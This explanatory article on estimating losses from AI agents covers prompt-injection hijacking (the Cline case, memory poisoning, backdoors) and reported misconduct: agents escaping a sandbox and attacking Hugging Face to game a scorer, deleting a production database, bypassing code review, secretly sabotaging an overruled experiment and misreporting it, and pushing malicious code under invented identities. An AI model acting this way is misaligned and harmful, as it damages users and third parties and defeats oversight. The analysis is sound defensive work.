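# Estimating losses from AI agents: the hijacked agent and the agent with its own goals

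## Two ways an AI agent can cause a loss

An AI agent is a software system that runs on a large language model and carries out tasks for a user by operating other software. The term has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) uses it loosely for any system that pursues a goal for a user with the help of outside tools. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more strictly as a system that takes in information from its surroundings, keeps track of its state over many turns, makes and executes plans, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

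An AI agent that goes wrong can be expensive because it can change things itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent may hold a company's passwords, read its mail, run commands on its servers and call its payment services, so a bad output can directly delete data or transfer money. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the potential damage grows with the permissions the user has granted.

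Anyone who deploys agents, or insures a company that does, needs to estimate that damage, and the estimate depends on where the harm starts. An outsider can take over an agent that was otherwise doing its job, or the agent can pursue something its operator never asked for. Most methods for quantifying agent risk assume the harm starts with an outsider.

### The confused deputy

The outsider usually uses prompt injection, which is text planted in what an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because a language model doesn't clearly separate the instructions it should follow from the material it should only process. Suppose an agent manages someone's inbox, and a stranger sends an email with hidden instructions to collect the sensitive messages and forward them to an outside address. The stranger doesn't need a password or a way to break in, because the agent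 already has access to the inbox and forwards the messages itself.

In computer security, this is called the confused deputy problem, in which someone tricks a privileged program into misusing its authority. The original example, which Norm Hardy described in 1988, was a compiler with permission to write to the directory where the system kept its billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Like the email agent, the compiler stayed within its own permissions.

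A defender can therefore do a lot to protect against prompt injection without knowing anything about the model's aims. The email attack fails if the agent lacks any one part of what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

A *hijacked agent* does harm because an outsider's input has redirected it toward the outsider's aim. An *agent with its own goals* does harm in pursuit of a goal its operator did not give it, with no outsider directing it, so the operator faces an adversary that already has access to its systems. Many accidents fit neither description and form a third class. In these, an agent may take a harmful step beyond what the user allowed in order to finish its assigned task (an *overeager action*), or it may be wrong about what a command will do.

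### Three incidents from 2026

Cline is an open-source coding assistant. In December 2025 its maintainers added an agent, running Anthropic's model Claude, to sort the problem reports that users file on the project's public page. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), anyone with an account on the site could file a report, and the agent that read it could run commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan in *Clinejection*, found that an instruction planted in a report could steer the agent and give an attacker a way to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software. Khan told the company on 1 January, but it did not fix the problem until Khan went public on 9 February. Cline then removed the agent within half an hour, but it deleted the wrong credential while replacing the ones it used for publishing.

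On 17 February an unknown party used the surviving credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed the AI agent OpenClaw on users' machines without their consent. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the number of downloads at roughly 4,000. Khan calls the report-sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that it was used, and the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1680*, also qualifies this step with "reportedly". If the party did get in through that agent, the incident is an example of a hijacked agent.

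AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no outside attacker involved. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI-driven intruder had broken into its systems, and it reported the intrusion to the police (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been running with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but the agents got onto the internet, left one another messages in a shared software store, and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

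OpenAI's account mostly suggests that these agents were overeager rather than pursuing a goal of their own. The OpenAI technical report describes the intrusion as a "byproduct" of attempts to solve the test. Stronger evidence is that the misconduct was concentrated on tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. There were 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with an independent aim would have had little reason to misbehave mainly where honest work had failed.

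OpenAI has an interest in the milder reading, so the outside check matters. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

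The label does not fit every agent, though. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for what they called the "collective", which their assigned tasks do not explain. The incident is best classified as an overeager action in which a small minority of agents had drifted into goals of their own. OpenAI names four patterns behind it: cheating for reward, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It does not list a hidden goal, meaning a lasting aim that conflicts with the operator's and that the model does not reveal.

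The third incident, smaller and simpler, happened at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when a credential failed to match. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the founder, Jer Crane, the agent found another credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. The volume held the live customer database and its backups, and deleting it took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars.

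When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's later account of its own conduct is weak evidence about causes, but the sequence of events supports this one. Nobody planted an instruction, and the deletion served no purpose beyond clearing the obstacle. The hosting company, Railway, had protections meant for people, such as the 48-hour delay before a deletion takes effect that Abdelwahab describes on its blog. But the agent used the programming interface, which by Crane's account required no confirmation. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway and Crane later said the data had been restored.

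### Two tests for sorting cases

One way to identify a hijacked agent is to ask whether the harm would have happened without the hostile input. If the likely account of the Cline attack is correct, that harm would not have happened. The PocketOS and Hugging Face cases involved no hostile input. This test therefore separates hijacked agents from the other two classes, but it can't distinguish those two from each other.

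Cline's agent would not have acted differently if it had learned of the defence, although the person behind the planted text might have. The PocketOS agent is a little harder to judge. When it met an obstacle, it looked for and found a second credential, which is a kind of workaround. But nothing in Crane's account suggests that it would have disguised the deletion or waited for a quieter moment, and a request for confirmation might well have prevented the deletion.

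At Hugging Face, some agents clearly did change their behaviour in response to a defence, although it did not exist. They had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a correct answer obtained by cheating. Most already had their answers, but they kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get past that check, which OpenAI's own version of the scorer did not contain.

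So an agent can be overeager in its aim and still adapt like an opponent. The first test is about whose aim the harm serves, and the second is about which kind of arithmetic applies. The second matters more for estimating losses, because a success rate measured against one defence may not hold against the next.

Some cases are hard to classify with either test. Agents often keep notes between sessions, and Chu describes how a planted document can corrupt those notes and change what the agent does weeks later in an unrelated session. Deleting the document at that point has no effect. The first test works only if "removed" means removed before the agent read the document, and on that reading the agent is hijacked. The estimator still has to be careful with dates, because the attempt and the loss can fall in different months, and a filter on incoming text will flag nothing on the day of the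 harm.

A model that an outsider has poisoned in training is a worse case. The hostile input is in the training data or directly in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). This is a hijacking by origin, because there would be no harm without the poison. But the company that deploys the model has no hostile input to filter, and the outsider may never touch the system again. How to estimate the risk therefore depends on what the outsider planted. If it is a fixed response to a trigger phrase, the agent does not adapt, and the methods for hijacked agents still mostly apply. If it is a goal that the model pursues by planning, the operator should estimate the risk as though the goal were the agent's own, because the loss does not depend on who put it there.

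The Hugging Face incident is a real example of one agent persuading another. An agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after noting in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. Considered alone, the first agent resembles a hijacked one, because it might not have resumed without the message. But the message came from another of OpenAI's agents, so if the whole group is treated as one system, no outsider was involved. If an attacker had controlled the agent that sent the message, the case would be an ordinary hijacking carried out through another agent. The classification depends on which agents the operator treats as one system, and for estimating losses it is sensible to include every agent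 the operator runs.

### The basic estimate

The simplest estimate of the loss over a period, say a year, is a product of three numbers:

*expected loss = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × loss per success*

If a company's agents meet 1,000 hostile messages a year, 1% of them work, and each success costs $10,000, the expected loss is $100,000.

An estimate has to define what counts as one attempt, and use the same definition when counting attempts and when measuring the success rate. In the Hugging Face incident, an attempt could be each exploit the agents tried, some of which failed according to OpenAI, each of the 700 agents that joined the attack, or the whole intrusion, which succeeded. The success rate depends on this choice, and it is 100% if the whole intrusion counts as one attempt. The natural unit is a hostile input for a hijacked agent and a task performed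 for an overeager one. For an agent with its own goals, it is an occasion when the agent finds it worthwhile to act, and how often that happens may depend on the defence.

The first two factors don't depend only on the model either. OpenAI later found that its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial product.

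The loss per success can also vary enormously, as the Cline incident shows. *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) rates the severity as "low" because the program the intruder added was harmless in itself. But the same weakness had also exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, and Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs. An intruder who used those credentials to send out something malicious while they still worked could have done far more damage, with the same number of attempts and the same chance of success.

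This is why the average is not enough. Suppose a second company's only risk is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $100 million. Its expected annual loss is also $100,000. If the attempts against the first company are independent, between 4 and 16 will succeed in about 19 years out of 20, costing it between $40,000 and $160,000 a year. The second company will lose nothing in 999 years out of 1,000.

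The two companies' yearly losses differ in variance, which measures spread around the average. For *N* independent attempts, each with chance *p* of success and a fixed loss *L* per success, the variance of the yearly total is *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × *L*². Because the loss is squared, making it ten times larger and a small chance of success ten times smaller leaves the average unchanged but increases the variance about tenfold. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about $31,000 for the first company and about $3.2 million for the second.

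The second company will also struggle to learn its own risk from experience. It has a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a loss, and would still have a 90% chance if its true yearly risk were ten times higher. Ten years without a loss is therefore only weak evidence that its expected loss is $100,000 rather than $1 million. A reserve of $5 million would cover the first company's losses in almost any year, but it would be far too small for the second company in the year its loss happened. The second company could buy insurance, which works if the insurer's other clients don't have large losses in the same year.

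## Estimating losses from a hijacked agent

The loss from each successful hijacking can be split into what the agent can reach and what the damage costs, because a company can take away an agent's passwords but has little control over the cost of a leaked customer record. The estimate then has four steps: how often the company's agents read hostile text, how often that text hijacks an agent, what the hijacked agent can reach, and what the resulting damage costs.

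FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a method for estimating security risks in dollars, multiplies the same three numbers as the basic estimate under different names. "Threat event frequency" is the number of hostile encounters in a year. "Vulnerability" is the chance that an encounter succeeds, which depends on the attacker's skill and the strength of the controls. "Loss magnitude" is the loss per success, including direct costs such as legal fees and secondary ones such as damage to the company's reputation.

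FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* estimates the losses from an agent that looks up a company's suppliers on the public web, compares the findings with internal records and emails the suppliers about security problems. The agent scans 500 suppliers a day. The article assumes that one scan in 200 leads to a damaging email, and that each costs $50,000 to $250,000 in legal fees and settlements. That makes 2.5 damaging emails a day, but the article uses 2.5 a week and estimates an annual loss of $6 million to $12 million. With the daily figure, the annual loss would be at least $45 million.

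The one-in-200 rate is a bigger problem than the slip. It counts hallucinations together with successful injections, although a hallucination needs no attacker and a filter on incoming text won't stop it. It also combines the first two steps of the estimate, the share of pages that are hostile and the share of hostile pages whose injections succeed, though researchers have now measured both.

### How often agents read hostile text

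Hostile text is rare on the open web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Many of these came from site owners who wanted to keep AI crawlers away from their content or catch bots filling in forms. Adding results from two other search services brought the full collection to 15,387 injections. More than half of these told the agent to produce junk, and only 13 tried to extract data.

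At the average rate for the web, the FAIR Institute's supplier agent would encounter about 1.5 injections of any kind a year if it read one page per scan. The article's assumption implies more than 900 damaging emails a year. But the web average may be too low for this agent, because a supplier that knows an AI is grading its security has a reason to plant an injection.

The newest count covers GitHub, the code-hosting site where Cline's agent sorted problem reports. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million problem reports, proposed code changes and comments for text that the site hides from human readers but passes on to agents. They found 2,281 cases of hidden text meant for an AI, or 16 per million items. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, and 43 were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one in every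 3.3 million items.

An average like this can be too high or too low for a given project. More than half of the 43 attacks targeted the agents that a project's maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run tests, so a project with a well-known agent of this kind faces more attacks than average and most others face fewer. Both counts also miss some attacks, because the web search could find only phrases on its list and the GitHub search could find only hidden text. The GitHub search would have missed an instruction in the visible title of a report, which is how the Cline attack began, according to LWN.

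The rate is also changing. Google did its own web search and found that most matches were educational material about prompt injection. Among the rest, the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, though neither Google nor a second research team saw signs of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. A company that uses last year's count should probably adjust it upward.

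### How often the text takes hold

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 496 tasks using working tools, including email, files and a simulated bank account. Each task ran in a sealed environment that recorded what the agent changed, so an agent that acted unsafely could not pass by giving a safe reply. On average, 9% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome when the hostile text was in something the agent read for its task, such as an email or a web page. The average was 42% when the hostile instruction was in the agent's stored memory and 62% when the agent had a malicious add-on, or "skill", installed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored all the runs and was itself rated the safest of the 12 models, so the ranking deserves some caution.

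The tests that produced the 42% and 62% figures began with the memory already corrupted or the add-on already in place, so they measure the chance of harm once an attacker has got that far. They therefore can't replace the 9% in the estimate. If one in 50 attempts to corrupt an agent's memory succeeded (an invented figure), the chance of harm per attempt would be 2% × 42%, or 0.84%, well below the 9% for ordinary injection.

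The 9% also averages over very different models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had unsafe rates of about 1% or less with each of the test's three wordings of the hostile instructions. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small model, ranged from 20% to 37%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unsafe rate was 7% with one wording and 39% with another on the same tasks. A buyer who saw only one of those rates could misjudge the expected loss by a factor of more than five.

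Developers publish their own attack success rates in system cards, the reports that describe a model's abilities and risks. In OpenAI's August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 card, hostile instructions in material the agent was processing succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time, depending on the version of the model, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Attacks typed in directly by a user succeeded against the Sol version about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic notes that these figures are the share of test attacks that succeeded, not the probability of a breach in real use.

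Safeguards around the model can matter more than the model itself. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 4.8 without Anthropic's safeguards therefore shouldn't use the 0.5% figure to estimate its losses.

Newer models seem to be better still. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, in which a user tries to persuade a model to break its rules.

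Real injections are mostly cruder than the ones in these tests. Khodayari and colleagues showed real injections to 13 models. Smaller models reading plain text complied most often, in up to 8% of trials, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and no model carried out any after the researchers removed the hidden comments.

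The first two steps therefore have to describe the same attackers. A count of crude injections on the web should be multiplied by the success rate of crude injections. Using the success rate of expert testers instead would overstate the loss from these untargeted attacks. A company that expects to be targeted would understate its loss if it used the rate for crude injections.

### Repeated attempts

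An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is

*1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

and in general it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* attempts with a chance *p* each.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate the chance that repeated attempts succeed. In Anthropic's system card from February 2026, as reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. At that rate, the formula gives a 98% chance of at least one success by the 20th attempt and near certainty by the 200th. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

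This is probably because some targets are much harder than others, and a text that fails once against a hard target tends to fail again. As an extreme case, suppose one agent set-up in 100 is always hijacked and the other 99 never are. The average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who picks one set-up at random and tries it 100 times has a 1% chance of succeeding, rather than the 63% chance they would have if each attempt were independent.

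Learning from failed attempts has the opposite effect. If an attacker starts at a 1% chance of success and improves by a tenth of a percentage point after each failure, the probability of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 99.8%. Assuming independence can therefore make the formula's answer too high if the attacker repeats a failed approach, or too low if the attacker improves it.

If 100 attempts succeed 1% of the time on average and each success causes the same loss, the expected loss is that of one success, whether or not the attempts are independent. The formula matters when the first success gives the attacker everything there is to take, such as a credential for publishing software, because the loss then depends on the chance of at least one success. If the attacker learns from earlier attempts, the 1% no longer holds, so the expected number of successes changes too.

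There is good evidence that attackers do better when they can adapt. In one part of AgentCanary, an attacking model rewrote its requests after seeing how the agent had responded to earlier ones. The unsafe rate rose from 22% to 39% for GPT-5.4 and from 24% to 50% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It fell for both Claude models, but the fall for Opus 4.6, from 28% to 20%, was only four of 46 tasks and could be chance. The requests also came through the user's own channel instead of planted text, so the results are at best a rough guide to hijacking.

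Larger studies have had similar results. In 2025, Zou and colleagues ran a public competition in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. A little over 60,000 attempts worked, or about 3%, yet nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to hold attack success rates near zero. Attacks designed for each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

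The FAIR Institute's article puts vulnerability close to 100% for a targeted attack on an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data and can act on the outside world without approval. That figure is far too high for the best current systems if it means the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but it is easier to defend if it means the chance that a skilled and patient attacker eventually gets in.

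### What the agent can reach and what that costs

The damage from a successful injection depends on the agent's permissions and may be very small. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent in a tight sandbox, an isolated environment with few tools.

The simplest way to estimate the loss at this step is to count what the agent can access and multiply by the cost per item. The FAIR Institute's article uses an agent with access to 500,000 personal records at $150 per record, which gives a loss of $75 million. That figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that the attacker gets every record. For the supplier agent, the article recommends that a person approve each email, and it estimates that this and a few other controls would bring the annual loss below $50,000. The approval step limits what a fooled model can do, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool, and it works only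 if the person reads the emails, which the Frontier Model Forum warns that users may not do.

A company can also limit how much an agent does during a task. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) built a system on an idea from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. The idea is to measure the risk of each access, keep a running total and step in when the total passes a limit. This catches attacks that checks on individual actions miss. For example, a planted instruction might make an agent restart a service repeatedly, which keeps the service down even though the agent has permission for every restart.

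RATION counts the agent's tool calls, the calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes, rather than putting a dollar price on actions. For each type of task, it sets the limit at the level that 95% of past harmless runs stayed under. Some harmless runs will exceed the limit, so when a run does, the system only asks the agent to reconsider and then raises the limit by half. But if the user has set a limit, such as at most $200 per transfer, RATION blocks anything larger.

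On the hardest of four benchmarks, where another AI agent generated the attacks, RATION cut the attacks' average success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, the rate was 1.4% or lower. The user's limits may be the more useful part for estimating losses, because a cap on total transfers also limits what one hijacking can steal through transfers. The activity counts track damage less well. PocketOS lost its live database and backups to a single deletion, which would barely change a count of actions.

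### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents. Together they meet 2,000 hostile texts a year, 1% of these take hold, and each success costs $20,000 on average. All of these figures are invented. The expected loss is

*2,000 × 1% × $20,000 = $400,000 a year*

which corresponds to 20 successful hijackings.

At the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web, the agents would have to read about 250 million pages a year to find 2,000 that contain injections, or nearly 700 pages per agent per day. Most companies' agents probably read less than that, and most of the injections would not be aimed at anything valuable. The figure of 2,000 is more realistic for a company whose agents open mail from strangers, or one that attackers have singled out.

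The success rate is just as important and easier to get wrong. The expected loss would be $200,000 at 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent with safeguards, and $3.6 million at 9%, the AgentCanary average. The company could cover much of the difference between those two losses by changing its model or adding safeguards, even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

Individual losses may also vary widely around the $20,000 average. Suppose that 99 hijackings in 100 cost about $10,000 and the other costs about $1 million because the agent has access to the payment system. The average is still about $20,000, but half of the expected loss comes from an event that happens once every five years on average. Removing that access would roughly halve the estimate, even if the agents remained just as easy to hijack. The average also doesn't show whether the 20 successes happen separately, and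 several may happen at once if all 1,000 agents run the same model and share its weaknesses.

### An opponent on the outside

The people who plant these texts choose their targets strategically, and some study them first. One in five of the GitHub attacks named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker had read the project's published set-up. But the attacker has to work from outside, which makes the loss easier to estimate.

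The attacker first has to get text in front of the agent. The company can see and control many of the routes that text can take, and an agent that reads only internal documents has a much smaller first factor than one that reads the public's email. The attacker also usually sees little of the defence. An open-source project may publish its agent's instructions, but someone who emails a private company often can't tell which filter stopped the message, or whether an agent read it. AgentCanary's adapting attacker could see how its target had behaved, which is more than most outsiders can see.

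Finally, even failed attempts leave evidence. The planted text stays in the mailbox or on the web page unless someone removes it, so a company that keeps what its agents read can count attempts as well as losses. It can also run the same texts against a new model or filter, as Nakibly and Babo did with the GitHub attacks, and measure the new success rate. The company shouldn't rely on the agents' own warnings to count attempts, because an agent can avoid harm without recognising the attack. In AgentCanary's indirect injection tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided an unsafe outcome more than 95% of the time but clearly recognised the attack in only 3% to 11% of runs, depending on the wording.

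## How often agents act against their users without an outside attacker

A company estimating losses from hijacking starts by counting the hostile texts its agents read. When an agent does harm with no outsider involved, there are no such texts, so the estimate has to start from the agents themselves. For these estimates, people use "prevalence" to mean two quantities that behave very differently.

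Researchers can estimate the rate of harmful acts per task, such as the share of coding sessions in which an agent switches off a required test, by counting those acts. The estimate becomes more precise as they look at more tasks. The probability that a model has a hidden goal is a separate quantity, because it concerns a single fact about the model. All copies of a model run on the same weights, so if one copy has a hidden goal, the rest almost certainly have it too.

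### Why the rate of harmful acts doesn't give the probability of a hidden goal

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of one model, and each copy does one task a day. If the model does something harmful in 2% of tasks, the company should expect about 20 harmful acts a day. Now suppose there is a 2% chance that the model has a hidden goal. Because the copies share one model, there is a 98% chance that none of them are disloyal and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are. Human insiders are separate people, so a 2% prevalence among 1,000 employees would mean about 20 disloyal employees.

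A harmful act can still be evidence of a hidden goal, and Bayes' rule gives its weight:

*odds of a hidden goal after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence with a hidden goal ÷ chance of the evidence without one)*

Suppose someone estimates a 1% probability that a model has a hidden goal, then learns that the model skipped required tests in 2% of its coding tasks. If models with and without a hidden goal are equally likely to produce that record, the probability stays at 1%. If a model with a hidden goal is twice as likely to produce it, the probability rises to about 2%.

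Checking a million more tasks would measure the rate of skipped tests more precisely, but it might barely change the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely an act is from an agent with its own goals than from one without. That ratio depends mostly on the kind of act. Many models skip tests just to finish sooner, so a skipped test is weak evidence that an agent has its own goals. An act is much stronger evidence if it doesn't help with the task and the agent hides it.

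Some researchers study hidden behaviour directly, one model at a time. *AuditBench* (2026) measures how well an investigator can uncover implanted behaviours in 56 models that don't admit to them. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an automated investigator work together to look for models that had learned in training to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified three such models and did not flag two harmless ones. The sample is only five models, however many conversations the investigators had with each, and the three sabotaging models had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

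### Counts from simulated jobs

Most counts of harmful acts come from simulations in which one AI model works on a task while another simulates its environment, including colleagues and tools. In *Gram*, Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) ran Google DeepMind's Gemini models through 17 such scenarios in coding and research. Some gave the model a reason to protect itself or seek power. In others, sabotage would have helped the model finish a legitimate task in a way the user didn't intend. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. Google DeepMind's post about the work, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, gives a rate of up to 8% when the model simulating the environment tried to provoke misconduct instead of just watching.

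Many of these cases had fairly mundane explanations. Sometimes Gemini recognised the scenario as fiction and played a rogue AI. At other times it pursued its assigned goal past limits the user had not stated. To test such explanations, the researchers reran scenarios with details changed. In one scenario, the agent had to summarise a budget spreadsheet that included a recommendation to replace the agent, and it committed sabotage in 6.2% of runs. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut the rate to 0.2%. More realistic surroundings and fewer nudges generally brought sabotage close to zero.

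Google DeepMind also ran a test that comes closer to looking for a hidden goal. It gave three Gemini models coding tasks based on its internal safety software, in a simulated environment. Each task offered a chance to weaken a safeguard, which an agent doing its job would have no reason to take. In one task, the model reviewed an upgrade to the software that monitors models like itself for scheming. None of the three models schemed unless the researchers added prompts that gave it a hidden goal or encouraged it to act more independently.

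Other realistic tests have had similar results. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* reports no egregious scheming in 160 audits of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though in one case the model considered sabotage unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had four models work as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

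Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse in one of the scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog. The agent runs experiments for a fictional AI project, and the project lead has overruled its objection to one that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. In one run, Gemini replaced a file that the experiment needed with one full of zeros, so the experiment seemed to work but changed nothing. It then reported success and admitted the swap only when the project lead asked pointed questions.

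Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in another eight. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, interfered secretly in one run of 20. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though they often blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. Secret interference averaged 5% of runs across the 12 models, but this average is not much use to a buyer because Gemini produced 11 of the 12 cases.

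Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and they refined this one mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results therefore show that the behaviour is possible and recurs, but not how often it would happen at a real company. Twenty runs per model is also a small sample. A model that sabotaged its work in 10% of runs would have a 12% chance of showing no sabotage in 20 runs.

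In another of their scenarios, the agent finds that its company is misreporting a safety result. Agents sent confidential information outside the company without permission in 9 of 260 runs (3.5%). A third scenario produced much higher rates but doesn't belong in this count, because the agent harmed investors by obeying its user. The user, a founder, asked the agent to alter records that could expose the founder's financial misconduct. DeepSeek V4 did so in all 20 runs. Rates differed greatly even between two Google models, with Gemini 3 Flash altering the records in 13 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none.

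*The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 agents in scenarios with no malicious request and no malfunctioning software. Risky behaviour was common across models, and its rate depended strongly on the agent's persona and on whether the scenario was presented as real. The paper calls the problem "intrinsic value misalignment" because it arises from the agent's own decisions. In one example, an agent that summarises patient records at an overwhelmed hospital proposes sending them to an outside service. This is an overeager action, since the agent would breach patients' privacy to finish its assigned work faster. A high rate of intrinsic value misalignment therefore doesn't imply a high rate of hidden goals.

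### Counts from real use

Simulations deliberately put an agent in a tempting situation, so they can't show how often such situations come up in ordinary work. Measuring that requires records of real use. *SWE-chat* is a public dataset of sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Researchers had an AI judge check 8,600 sessions, drawn from that dataset and from their own work, for two kinds of misconduct.

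In the first kind, the agent skipped, disabled or faked a check on its work without the user's permission. The researchers counted a case as severe if it had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production, or if the agent acted blatantly. They found severe cases in 1.9% of sessions. In 1.8% of sessions, they found severe cases of an agent overstating how complete or well tested its work was. Some sessions may contain both, so adding the two rates could count those sessions twice.

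In one severe case, a project's rules required a person to approve any change to the main version of the code. The agent removed that requirement, merged its own changes and then put the requirement back. The project's software deployed the new code automatically. The agent had told the user it was merging the changes but never mentioned that no one had approved them.

The 1.9% rate could be too low or too high for a particular company. Many sessions had no required review for the agent to evade, so the rate must be higher among sessions that had one. But almost half of the severe cases came from a single user, possibly because that user had written unusually detailed review rules. A company with strict written rules may therefore record more violations than a company with none, even if its agents behave no worse.

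At a rate of 1.9%, a company with 10,000 coding sessions a year would have about 190 severe cases. Some of these may cost the company nothing, because a blatant case counts as severe even if someone catches it in time. To estimate its losses, the company would also need to know what share of the cases lead to a loss and how large those losses are.

METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, describes 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It shows what the worse cases look like, but it can't be used to estimate how often they occur. METR scores each incident for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task. Twenty-five incidents involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from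 its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

The catalogue has no denominator, and its contents depend heavily on who publishes what. Anthropic's system cards supplied 21 of the incidents. Another 18 came from METR's own tests of what models can do, in which it found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. A company therefore can't use the 25 incidents to estimate what share of all misconduct involves deception. Some of the most serious incidents may also be missing, because METR relies mainly on what companies notice and choose to report.

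### Tests that reached real people

In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI test took harmful action against people who had nothing to do with it. The institute ran seven models 122 times on a task that involved breaking into a simulated network to retrieve protected data, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

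In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

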